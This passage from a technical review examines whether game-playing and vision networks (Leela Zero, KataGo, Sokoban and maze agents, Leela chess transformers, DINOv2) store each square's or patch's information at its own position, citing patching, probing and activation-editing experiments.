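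Without a breaker, the mean log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925, equivalent to a probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, it was −3.375, or 3.4%. Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and patched in activations from the matching boards with one. Replacing channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 produced 79.9% of the full effect, using the same normalised measure as other patching experiments. Applied to the averages, this gives

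patched log probability = −0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) = −2.883

This is equivalent to a probability of 5.6%, down from 39.7% without the patch. A real breaker reduces it to 3.4%. Measured in probabilities, the patch would account for 94% of the change a real breaker causes, so the percentage depends on the scale.

The patch replaces 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 of the 462,080 numbers in those five layers. Patching the next most important channel, 244, in the same way has an effect of only 15.7%, which would leave the probability at about 27%. This is strong evidence that the network concentrates the relevant information in a single channel.

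It also does so about as early as possible. Information can travel only two rows or columns per block, so the breaker in Du's example needs at least four layers to affect the activations at the ladder move's position. By layer 4, channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards.

The computation that produces the channel is much less compact. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations in layers 0 to 3 that help form it, but together they recover only 31.5% of the ladder effect, about two fifths of what patching channel 118 recovers.

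Channel 118 has a large effect, but it does not detect ladders. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. It seems to indicate whether something blocks a particular diagonal, and other parts of the network must determine whether a ladder exists. The patching results alone couldn't show which of the two the channel indicates, because a ladder was present on all of Du's paired boards.

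The channel also works for only one direction. A Go board looks the same after a quarter turn, but a convolution treats a rotated copy of its kernel as a different filter, so the network must learn each direction separately. Du's collaborators found similar early channels for the other three directions.

Because Du replaced all of channel 118, the experiment doesn't show which positions matter. The information might matter only at the ladder move's position, or all along the diagonal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about channels than about spatial alignment.

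### KataGo's route for global information

KataGo handles facts about the whole board with its global pooling layers. At two or three blocks, it summarises one group of channels and uses the result to adjust another. For each channel k in the first group, it computes the mean m_k and the maximum M_k over the board. It then adds the same number to every position in a channel c of the second group:

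new x_c(p) = x_c(p) + b_c + Σ_k [ u_ck · m_k + v_ck · m_k · (w − 14)/10 + t_ck · M_k ]

Here p is a position, w is the width of the board, and b, u, v and t are learned. KataGo trains on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, so the middle term lets the effect of the mean depend on the board's size. The sum doesn't depend on p, so the adjustment is the same at every position.

KataGo's policy head also uses global pooling to score passing. It calculates the score directly from pooled numbers because, as *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* notes, passing has no location on the board, so the network doesn't need to free a row for it. The value head also uses averages over the board. These give every position the same weight, so a checkerboard pattern would almost cancel out, and training the value head does not encourage one.

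Another part of the value head encourages activations to line up with the board. It predicts who will own each intersection at the end of the game, using a 1×1 convolution that reads only the activations at that intersection. A wrong prediction about one corner therefore produces a training signal in that corner, whereas the game's result gives only one signal for the whole board.

Global pooling and the ownership and score predictions both make KataGo's training more efficient. After equal amounts of computation, the full version reached 1,329 Elo, compared with 1,153 without global pooling and 1,139 without the predictions. The version without global pooling still used pooling to calculate the score for passing, so this comparison doesn't measure how well the network would do if it had to store that value on the grid.

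Global pooling also doesn't guarantee that each position contains only local information, because it copies facts about the whole board to every position, where they take up part of the channels' capacity. But it removes the main reason to store local information away from its square. One could test whether it prevents this displacement by training two networks that differ only in whether they use pooling, and looking for shifted channels in both.

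### Image patches that lose their own contents

Vision transformers also need somewhere to store global information. They divide an image into small patches and give each patch a token, much as a chess transformer may give each square a token. An extra token, called CLS, usually represents the image as a whole, but *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some patch tokens also hold information about the whole image.

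In the largest version of the image model DINOv2, about 2.4% of patch tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These *high-norm* tokens mostly belong to plain background patches that look like their neighbours. They appear around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what each token contains. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues later repeated the main tests in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026).

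| What the probe predicts | Study | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's place in the image | Darcet and colleagues | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Patch's place in the image | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Main object in the image | Darcet and colleagues | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Main object in the image | Baxevanakis and colleagues | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| Type of aircraft | Darcet and colleagues | 17.1% | 79.1% |

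High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Probes reconstruct a patch's pixels less accurately from these tokens. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses tokens whose patches add little information.

Leela Zero's top row is a milder case than DINOv2, because plane B still holds the contents that plane A displaces. The affected location is also the same on every board in Leela Zero, while in DINOv2 it depends on the image. This makes sense because padding marks the same edges on every board, while attention can respond to what a patch contains.

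Darcet and colleagues solved this by adding a few tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any patch. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens. DINOv2 also got better at locating objects from its patch tokens, improving from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark. Registers are now standard in some designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), which has four.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that this storage can also be moved after training. In OpenCLIP, another image model, about ten neurons determine which tokens become high-norm. Copying these neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and setting them to zero elsewhere made the high-norm token appear at that patch. The same method could move it to an added token outside the image. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced classification accuracy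 by about 20%, so the model does need the storage, though not at any particular patch.

It is less certain how widely this applies. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in some small models but not in others, and two transformers that process images at several scales behaved differently. In one of them, PVT-b2, the positions of high-norm tokens in the image could be recovered perfectly from the tokens themselves. The cause of the high norms is still unknown.

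Recent studies disagree about what register tokens hold. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) reconstructed images from four registers alone and recovered some colour and texture, but lost most objects and spatial detail. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that, in one model, a probe can identify the image's class with about 90% accuracy from some registers but only 2% from others, which mainly absorb high norms.

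Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, associate high-norm patch tokens with texture and background rather than the meaning of the whole image. However, they studied the small version of DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no distinct group of high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, so their sample may consist largely of ordinary tokens.

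Removing the high norms may not return information to the patch it came from either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch whose vector is most similar to the whole-image vector lies on the main object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5% for one with registers, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. The convolutional network is an imperfect comparison because its whole-image vector is the average of its patch vectors.

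Shi and colleagues also limited how far information can travel within a transformer by restricting attention to small windows in every layer. The share of images in which the best-matching patch lay on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, so the restriction helped keep information about the object at the object's own patches. However, classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

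## Does editing one position change the network's behaviour on that square?

If a network uses each position for its own square, editing that position should change how the player treats that square. Du's patch of channel 118 covered the whole board, but in simpler grid games, researchers have written new information to just a few positions and watched where the player went.

### Writing a route into a Sokoban network

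Bush and colleagues edited the same Sokoban network they had probed. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, with 32 numbers at each position. Their single-position probes predicted a square's future moves almost as well as probes on a 3×3 patch. Each single-position probe has one vector of 32 numbers for each answer (up, down, left, right or never). It scores each answer by multiplying the numbers at a position by that answer's vector, then picks the answer with the highest score.

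The edit uses these vectors in reverse. To write answer k at column x and row y, Bush and colleagues added its vector w_k to the cell state g there:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + α · w_k

This raises the probe's score for answer k by α times the squared length of w_k. In the main experiment, α was 1.

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which a box can reach its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting the levels gave 200 of each type. Without edits, the player always chooses the short route. They added the vector for "never" at positions along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the player then solved the whole level using the long route.

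For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five trained and five untrained probes.

| Edited layer | Player's path, trained | Player's path, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

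The trained vectors did better in every case, but some random vectors also worked well. In layer 3, the random vectors' success rates for the player's path averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five random probes, at least one must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can divert the player from it. The box's route in layer 3 gives clearer evidence that the content of the edit matters, because the random vectors almost always failed there.

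Random vectors test whether the choice of vector matters, but not whether its location does. To test location, one could add the trained vectors two squares away from the intended positions and see whether the success rate falls. The existing results offer indirect evidence that location matters. Writing "never" on the short route makes the player avoid that route but still use the long one, so the vector doesn't discourage movement everywhere. The rotated levels also put the routes in different parts of the grid, which rules out a fixed preference for one side of the board.

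The plan that the probes read from the network also changes after an edit. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, they wrote a direction only at the first square of the longer route, and the network computed the rest, so that the plan four moves later follows that route.

### What a single position can do

Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits, α, and added directions at up to three positions along the longer route. Edits failed when α was too low or too high. Bush and colleagues suggest that a weak edit barely changes what the network represents, while a strong one pushes its activations outside their normal range. Adding directions at more positions helped weak edits but made strong ones less successful.

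Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the player's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the player's path largely by avoiding certain squares. A single direction at the start of the long path is then often not enough, because the short path has not been ruled out.

Another set of 200 levels tests single positions more directly. The player starts near a box that stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target makes the level impossible, even though it looks like progress, because it blocks the corridor and another box and target are at the far end. The network fails all 200 levels, but it solves most of them if it has to stand still for a few moves first, which gives it more time to compute.

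Writing one direction into the activations at one position could have the same benefit as this extra time. One edit, made at the entrance, represented the player stepping into the corridor. Another, made at the box's position, represented the player pushing the box out of the way. In layer 2, the entrance edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the entrance edit.

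The entrance edit changed how the player treated the box on the neighbouring square. This is compatible with square-specific storage, because a network that uses a fact about one square should change its plans for other squares when that fact changes. The effects on other squares should still make sense given what the researcher wrote to the edited one.

### Channels that are one square off

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different Sokoban network with the same general design. It has three layers of 32 channels, and they trained it on 10×10 levels whose outer squares are always walls. Of its 59 path channels, 20 represent future box movements, 10 represent the player's movements and 29 combine several directions.

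Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and others represent later ones. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the second move is represented only in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then in a short-term channel as well.

When Taufeeque and colleagues laid the channels over the levels, many didn't line up. To measure each channel's shift, they predicted its activations from 17 maps, five showing the current contents of the squares and twelve showing future movements or the next action. They tried every shift of up to two squares in each direction, kept the one with the lowest error and checked the results by eye.

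Only 25 of the 96 channels fit best without a shift. Another 30 are one row too high, 18 are one column too far left, and 21 are both. The other two have different shifts. The table shows how these shifts affect a box that the player will push down from row 5, column 5, counting rows from the top.

| Layer and channel | Time horizon | Position that represents the push |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, channel 2 | Short | Row 5, column 4 |
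| First layer, channel 14 | Long | Row 5, column 5 |
| First layer, channel 20 | Long | Row 4, column 5 |
| Second layer, channel 14 | Long | Row 5, column 4 |
| Second layer, channel 17 | Short | Row 5, column 5 |
| Second layer, channel 19 | Short | Row 4, column 5 |

Each channel still gives a consistent map of the level, but the 32 numbers at one position in a layer don't all describe the same square. A researcher who edits several channels at once has to shift each edit separately.

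Almost all the shifts go up or left, which suggests a common cause. One possible cause is the pair of 4×4 convolutions this network uses to read the level. A 4×4 window has no central square, so it might cover one square before a position and two after it. Two such layers together would centre the window one square down and one to the right of the position. Information about a square would then tend to appear one position up and one to the left.

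The later 3×3 convolutions could remove this shift in some channels and keep it in others. Bush and colleagues' network uses 3×3 convolutions throughout, so it lacks this asymmetry. That may be why their single-position probes worked so well. Training two networks that differ only in the size of these first convolutions would test this explanation. If the explanation is correct, the shifts are a side effect of the architecture, unlike Leela Zero's row shift, which makes room for the value of passing.

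Other shifts have a clear purpose. The player must stand on the square above a box to push it down, so one kernel copies the signal for a downward box movement one row up, into a channel for the player's own movements.

With the shifts corrected, the maps predicted the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 66%, compared with 21% for maps of the current contents alone. The figures for the player's movements were 51% and 13%. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these correlations lower bounds, partly because the channels also represent plans that the network later rejects.

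A few activations near the edges don't seem to describe squares. In one channel, activations along the outer walls rise steadily as the level goes on, possibly tracking time. In another, a single entry near the right-hand edge may track time or the expected result. These labels are informal, but this use of the edge resembles that of the top row in Leela Zero.

### From one neuron to its neighbour

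Taufeeque and colleagues edited the labelled channels, which often changed the player's next action. Four of these channels mark the next action at the player's own square, and editing them succeeded in 98.9% of cases. An edit counted as a success if the player's next move was a chosen alternative out of just four possible actions. The test is therefore weaker evidence about distant squares than Bush and colleagues' test, which required the player to complete a different route.

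Edits to the player's movement channels succeeded less often, but the labels may still be right. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and they didn't exclude cases where the player was pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how one position affects the next. The network builds a route by copying activations from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If the route hits a wall, negative activations there spread back along the route and erase it. In one level, they made the negative activations near a wall positive. The network kept the blocked route and tried to continue it through the wall.

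A broader test used moments from 512 levels when the activation for a planned move suddenly fell by more than half after a neighbouring activation had become negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The difference may arise because the network also uses negative activations in the short-term channels to choose between competing directions. These results are good evidence that the network uses single neurons according to their place on the grid, although the test measured the effect on another activation rather than on the player's behaviour.

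In another experiment, they wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both routes stopped two squares short of the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route stopped three squares short and the short one stopped two squares short, the network chose the short one. The choice depended on where the written routes stopped, which is hard to explain unless the network treats the edited positions as places in the level. However, the experiment used only one level.

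The general design appeared in more than one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic search that allowed for shifts and found similar movement channels in four more networks with the same architecture.

### Moving the cheese with one activation

An earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), redirected a mouse in a maze by changing a single neuron in the convolutional network that guides it towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

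About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, while the mazes are on a 25×25 grid. Each position in a channel therefore corresponds to about 2.4 squares, so an edit can target a small region but not always a single square.

Mini and colleagues looked at the network's channels and found eleven that are active near the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and checked whether the most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

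A comparison with other channels supports this. Averaged over the open squares of 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels with their values from another maze changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when that maze had its cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made little difference when replacing those channels.

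Next, Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. For a path of t moves, they took the geometric mean:

P = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_t)^(1/t)

On 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. If every move had these probabilities, the mouse would follow a ten-move path without a mistake 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

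In a post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same researchers report that editing one activation works reliably for targets in the upper right, but less so as the target moves away from the path to the top-right corner. The network often fails to go to real cheese too, because its tendency to go to the corner competes with the cheese, so the failed edits don't show that it misreads the edited location.

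Mini and colleagues also tested whether location matters. They recorded the difference between the activations with and without cheese in one maze, then subtracted it from the activations in other mazes. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. They inspected examples rather than measuring a success rate, but the test is still useful because the edit stays the same while its distance from the cheese varies. Adding the difference instead did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese.

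A channel that looks like a map may still affect the output through its total activation. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that a maze network's final layers treat a high total in channel 121 as a sign that the path to the cheese goes up. This was nearly always correct in training. In unfamiliar mazes, the cheese was usually not in that direction, but the mouse still went up 96% of the time. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to Mini and colleagues' work, found that adding the same number at every position in a channel could completely redirect the player.

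Local edits need to be compared with uniform edits that add the same total activation. For channel 55, one could raise a single activation by 5.5, or raise all 256 activations by about 0.02 each. If only the first edit draws the mouse to a particular place, the network must be using the activation's location.

### Why chess and Go may differ

Bush and colleagues probed individual squares because Sokoban's rules are local, with each square's future depending on its neighbours. A Sokoban plan is also a route, so a direction on each square can describe most of it. A chess plan must allow for the opponent's replies, and different pieces may occupy the same square in different lines of play. Labelling e4 "a knight will move here" would not specify when the knight should move or what the opponent must do first.

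The Sokoban networks also reuse the same weights on every pass. Each channel's output returns to the same kernels, which favours keeping the channel's meaning the same across passes. Each layer of AlphaZero has its own weights, so an edit that works in one layer may mean something else in another. But this difference may not be decisive, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network built from ordinary residual layers.

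Network size is another obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 96 channels by eye, which would be much harder for the 5,120 in AlphaZero's chess network. They also caution that other networks, or the same kind of network in another game, may learn a different algorithm.

The output also makes some edits in chess less informative. In AlphaZero's last layer, changing the activations at e2 can directly change the scores for moves from e2, regardless of where earlier layers stored the information. A better test would write a fact, such as "the opponent defends this square", into one square's activations in a middle layer, and check whether the network stops recommending captures there but still recommends sensible moves elsewhere.

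A more immediate test is possible in Go, using Leela Zero's channel 118. A researcher could repeat Du's patch at only the ladder breaker's intersection, then only along the ladder's path, and then at the same number of intersections elsewhere. If patching the path had most of the original effect and patching elsewhere had almost none, the network would be using the channel's information at specific places on the board.

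## Do transformers with one token per square keep each square's information in its token?

In a chess transformer with one token per square, a researcher can replace the activations of one square's token and leave the other 63 tokens unchanged. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues) does this with Leela Chess Zero's policy network, without the full engine's search. It found that the tokens correspond to their squares, but that a token also comes to contain information about moves the players may make on its square later.

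### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 tactical puzzles on the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play, which includes the player's first move, the opponent's reply, the player's follow-up and sometimes more. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate.

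They wanted puzzles that Leela solves but a simple pattern-matcher would not. They used a convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters as a stand-in for the pattern-matcher. They kept a puzzle only if this small network gave each of the player's moves at most 10% probability and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which makes the line close to forced. This left 22,500 puzzles.

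The filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% in the original collection.

The same small network helped them choose the corrupted boards, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. The change had to reduce the probability Leela gave the winning move to below 10% but lower the small network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2.

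Leela's input normally includes seven earlier board states, which would also need corrupting. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to work without them, and it stayed just as strong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* keeps the history in most of its experiments because that is how people use the network.

### The destination of a later move

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. The corrupted square was influential in the early layers, and the first move's destination was influential in the late layers. In the middle layers, the follow-up move's destination became important. Its average effect in layer 10 was 1.88, more than three times the 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares.

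In the example, the follow-up's destination is h4, and the corrupted board differs from the original only at h6. The tokens for h4 therefore start identical on the two boards. Any difference between them in layer 10 must come from information the network has moved into h4's token, such as whether a rook arriving there would still give checkmate. The rook is on d4, so h4's token represents more than the current contents of its square.

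The starting squares of the moves have little effect, even though the policy head uses a move's starting and destination tokens together. The destination of the opponent's reply also has little effect when it differs from the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

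### What the 92% probe reads

The probe that predicts where the follow-up will land compares pairs of tokens. Let t be the destination of the first move, and h_y the token of square y after some layer. The probe gives each square y the score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

U and V are learned matrices that reduce each token to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Accuracy peaks at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the untrained copy.

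The same matrices apply to every square, so the probe can't learn special weights for h4. It can choose h4 only if h4's token and g6's token combine to give a high score. That may happen because h4's token stores the fact that the follow-up lands there, or because g6's token stores the destination and h4's token supplies only its own identity. Each token could identify its square from the start, because Leela's input to it includes which squares a piece could reach from there in one move.

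The untrained baseline can't distinguish these two cases, because a random network doesn't store the follow-up move anywhere. Patching h4's token changes Leela's choice, which suggests that the follow-up is stored there. A more direct test would be to have a probe predict, from each token alone, whether the follow-up lands on that token's square.

### From h4 back to g6

Any information that h4's token contains about the checkmate can help Leela choose the knight move only if it reaches a token that the policy head uses for that move. Attention can carry it there. Each of Leela's 15 layers has 24 attention *heads*, which are separate attention operations, each with its own 64×64 table of weights for passing information between squares.

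Patching the heads one at a time showed that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) has the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention scores connects the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

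Other heads pass information between squares that are one piece's move apart. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and found 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In the example, a rook on h4 would affect the squares it could attack from there, so the researchers blocked the rook heads from passing information from h4 to any square except the rook's starting square.

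This kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking information from a random square. The comparison with a random square shows that the effect depends on which square's token the information comes from.

The evidence is weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square. Most effects there are smaller but similar in kind. In L12H12, however, removing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than removing the one between the two destinations. The route from h4 to g6 may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices.

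### Which future moves a token represents

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where their moves land. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for one move's destination, and each new destination gets a new digit. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, and the player then moves to a different square. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

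Cruz confirmed that destinations matter and that starting squares have negligible direct effects. He also found that the destination of the player's fifth move (counting both sides' moves) can influence the choice of the first. The size of the effect depends on how the moves fit together:

| Puzzle set | Opponent's fourth move lands | Player's fifth move lands | Effect of patching the fifth move's destination |
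|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | Where the third move landed | On a new square | Strong |
| 11234 | On a new square | On another new square | Moderate |
| 11233 | On a new square | Where the fourth move landed | Weak |

A token doesn't automatically represent every future move to its square. Cruz suggests that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms, and that the seventh is near Leela's limit. Probes detected the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though still better than in a random network.

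L12H12 has its largest effect in 112 puzzles, where patching it lowers the log odds by 0.73. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. In 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect, which agrees with Jenner and colleagues' weaker results for puzzles without a capture on the first destination.

Probes can find the destinations of the opponent's moves, but the network has not been shown to use this information. Patching those squares has no significant direct effect when they differ from the destinations of the player's moves, though Cruz notes that patching can miss information that acts indirectly.

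He also studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Corrupting the tokens of the squares that matter for one line often made Leela switch to the other. There is no reason to expect general damage to the network to favour the alternative, so this is good evidence that Leela uses the tokens for moves that involve their squares.

### Learned features, square by square

Patching a whole token shows that its contents matter but doesn't identify them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the computation of BT4, a newer Leela transformer, into smaller parts by training sparse substitutes for each layer's attention and small network.

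The substitute for the small network is a *transcoder*. It takes a token x and computes

z = TopK(W x + b), ŷ = D z + d

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training brings ŷ close to the output of the original network. Each entry of z is a *feature*, so every feature has one activation per square. The substitute for attention also gives one number per feature and square, and records how much each of the other squares contributed.

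Lin and colleagues check a feature's meaning with a rule that specifies the squares where it should be active. The table shows some features' precision (how often the rule applies where the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active where the rule applies). Its layer numbers run from 0 to 14.

| Where the feature is active | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares with the player's own pawns | 0 | 100% | 100% |
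| Squares where the player's pawns can capture a piece | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares that the player's bishops can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook could give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Destination of the preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Starting square of the preferred move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| All squares, when the player is winning | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
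| All squares, when the player is losing | 14 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

These rules test location as well as meaning, because a feature that marked the right fact on the wrong square would have low precision. The pawn feature is weak evidence because the input already provides that fact at the right token. The capture and bishop features are much stronger evidence. To mark a piece that a pawn can capture, the network must bring information about the pawn from a neighbouring square and store the result at the square of the piece under attack.

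The feature for starting squares has a recall of only 1.7%. This could mean that Leela stores less about a move at its starting square, as the patching results suggest. But Leela may also represent starting squares with many narrower features, such as one per piece type, and each would then have low recall. Lin and colleagues think such splitting explains some of their low figures.

They chose the features in their table because they could interpret them, and others remain unexplained, so the table doesn't show what share of BT4's features are spatially aligned. It adds to the examples from AlphaZero by reporting how often each label fits across many boards.

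### Readable squares, less readable neurons

In the blind ratings by three chess players, transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5 for consistency, attention features 3.73 and the raw neurons of the layers' small networks 2.05. The players also found the neurons' patterns simpler, rating their complexity at 1.45, compared with 2.25 for transcoder features and 2.54 for attention features. They couldn't see which squares had contributed to the attention features, which may have lowered those features' scores.

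The neurons' low score is evidence against strong basis alignment in BT4, especially since these neurons, unlike the residual stream, have a privileged basis. If the players found even these neurons hard to interpret, e4's token probably stores its information in combinations of numbers, as in the toy network's "mixed" storage.

However, TopK makes every feature inactive on most squares, and rare patterns are often easier to describe. The study also doesn't compare neurons with random combinations of neurons. If the neurons scored 2.05 and random combinations scored 1.2, there would still be some basis alignment, though much less than in the learned features.

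### Telling Leela that a rook defends h7

Lin and colleagues edited individual features on a board where White can give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. Removing White's pawn from g2 raises the probability of the checkmating move to 91.7%, although the pawn plays no part in the checkmate.

They then left the pawn on the board and removed only the "own pawn" feature from g2's token in the first layer. The probability rose to 90.6%, almost as high as it would be without the pawn. For this decision, the network represents the pawn almost entirely through one feature on one square.

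Another edit changed a feature that the network has to compute, which marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. The feature is active on g7 but not on h7, because a knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7. Copying the activation from g7 to h7 reduced the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 9.3% and switched off several later features at h7 that represent attacks by the queen. This makes sense if BT4 treats the edited token as a description of h7, since the queen could not safely capture a defended pawn there.

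These edits come closer to testing square-specific use than replacing a whole token does, because the expected result depends on the meaning of the information they insert. But they were made on only one board. Copying the rook feature to other squares would show whether it discourages captures only on the edited square or tends to make the queen's attack look worse wherever it appears.

Across 1,000 random boards, Lin and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the preferred move comes from features at its own two squares. If E(p) is the total size of the effects of features at square p, the share is

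(E(start) + E(destination)) / Σ E(p)

The share rises with depth and is close to 1 by the last layer. The final value mostly reflects the design of the policy head. The lower values in earlier layers are more informative because they show that Leela first uses features all over the board, then gradually gathers the results where the policy head uses them.

### Geometry and content in Chessformer

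Chessformer's attention combines a *dot-product* score, which compares the contents of two tokens, with the geometric bias, GAB. Monroe and colleagues compared these two components on 30,000 boards in Maia-3, the Chessformer that predicts human moves.

For each square, they took the list of 64 scores that determine how much it receives from every square. They then measured how similar these lists are for the same square on different boards, and for different squares on the same board.

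| Average correlation | Geometric bias | Dot-product score |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different boards | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same board | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The dot-product score depends mainly on the board position, and in a given position it directs almost every token to the same few squares, usually those with important pieces. The geometric bias depends mainly on the token's own square and selects squares relevant to that location. In one example, a white rook on c1 receives information from a pinned black knight on c5. The dot-product scores favour important pieces, and the geometric bias favours squares a rook's move away.

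So tokens share information about important pieces, but each receives it according to the geometry around its own square. This helps explain how a token can represent facts about distant squares while remaining specific to its own. The geometric bias can change during a game. In the version for engine play, one head follows many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves in the endgame.

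Monroe and colleagues also trained a transcoder on Maia-3, for the fourth and fifth of its eight layers, and inspected the first 20 features from each. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is a fairer sample than a hand-picked set. They report that many of the features represent familiar tactics, such as forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. They could not interpret some features from the most strongly activating boards alone, but could once they saw which square was active.

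They chose these layers partly because early checks suggested these were the easiest to interpret, so other layers may be harder to interpret. They also labelled the features by inspection and didn't measure precision or recall. They call the results preliminary, and the more rigorous checks on BT4 are better evidence for the same conclusion.

### Small experiments on forks and kings

A knight fork attacks two pieces with one move, so the network has to combine information from several squares to recognise it. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, a forum post by Litman, studied forks of the king and queen in the smallest Maia-3 model. Litman used the logit lens to find when the forking move first received a high score. This happened just after the attention step in the sixth layer in about 92% of cases, compared with 18% for the model's second-best move.

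By the sixth layer, the tokens for the move's starting and destination squares must therefore contain enough information about the fork for the policy head to favour the move, even though the king and queen are on other squares.

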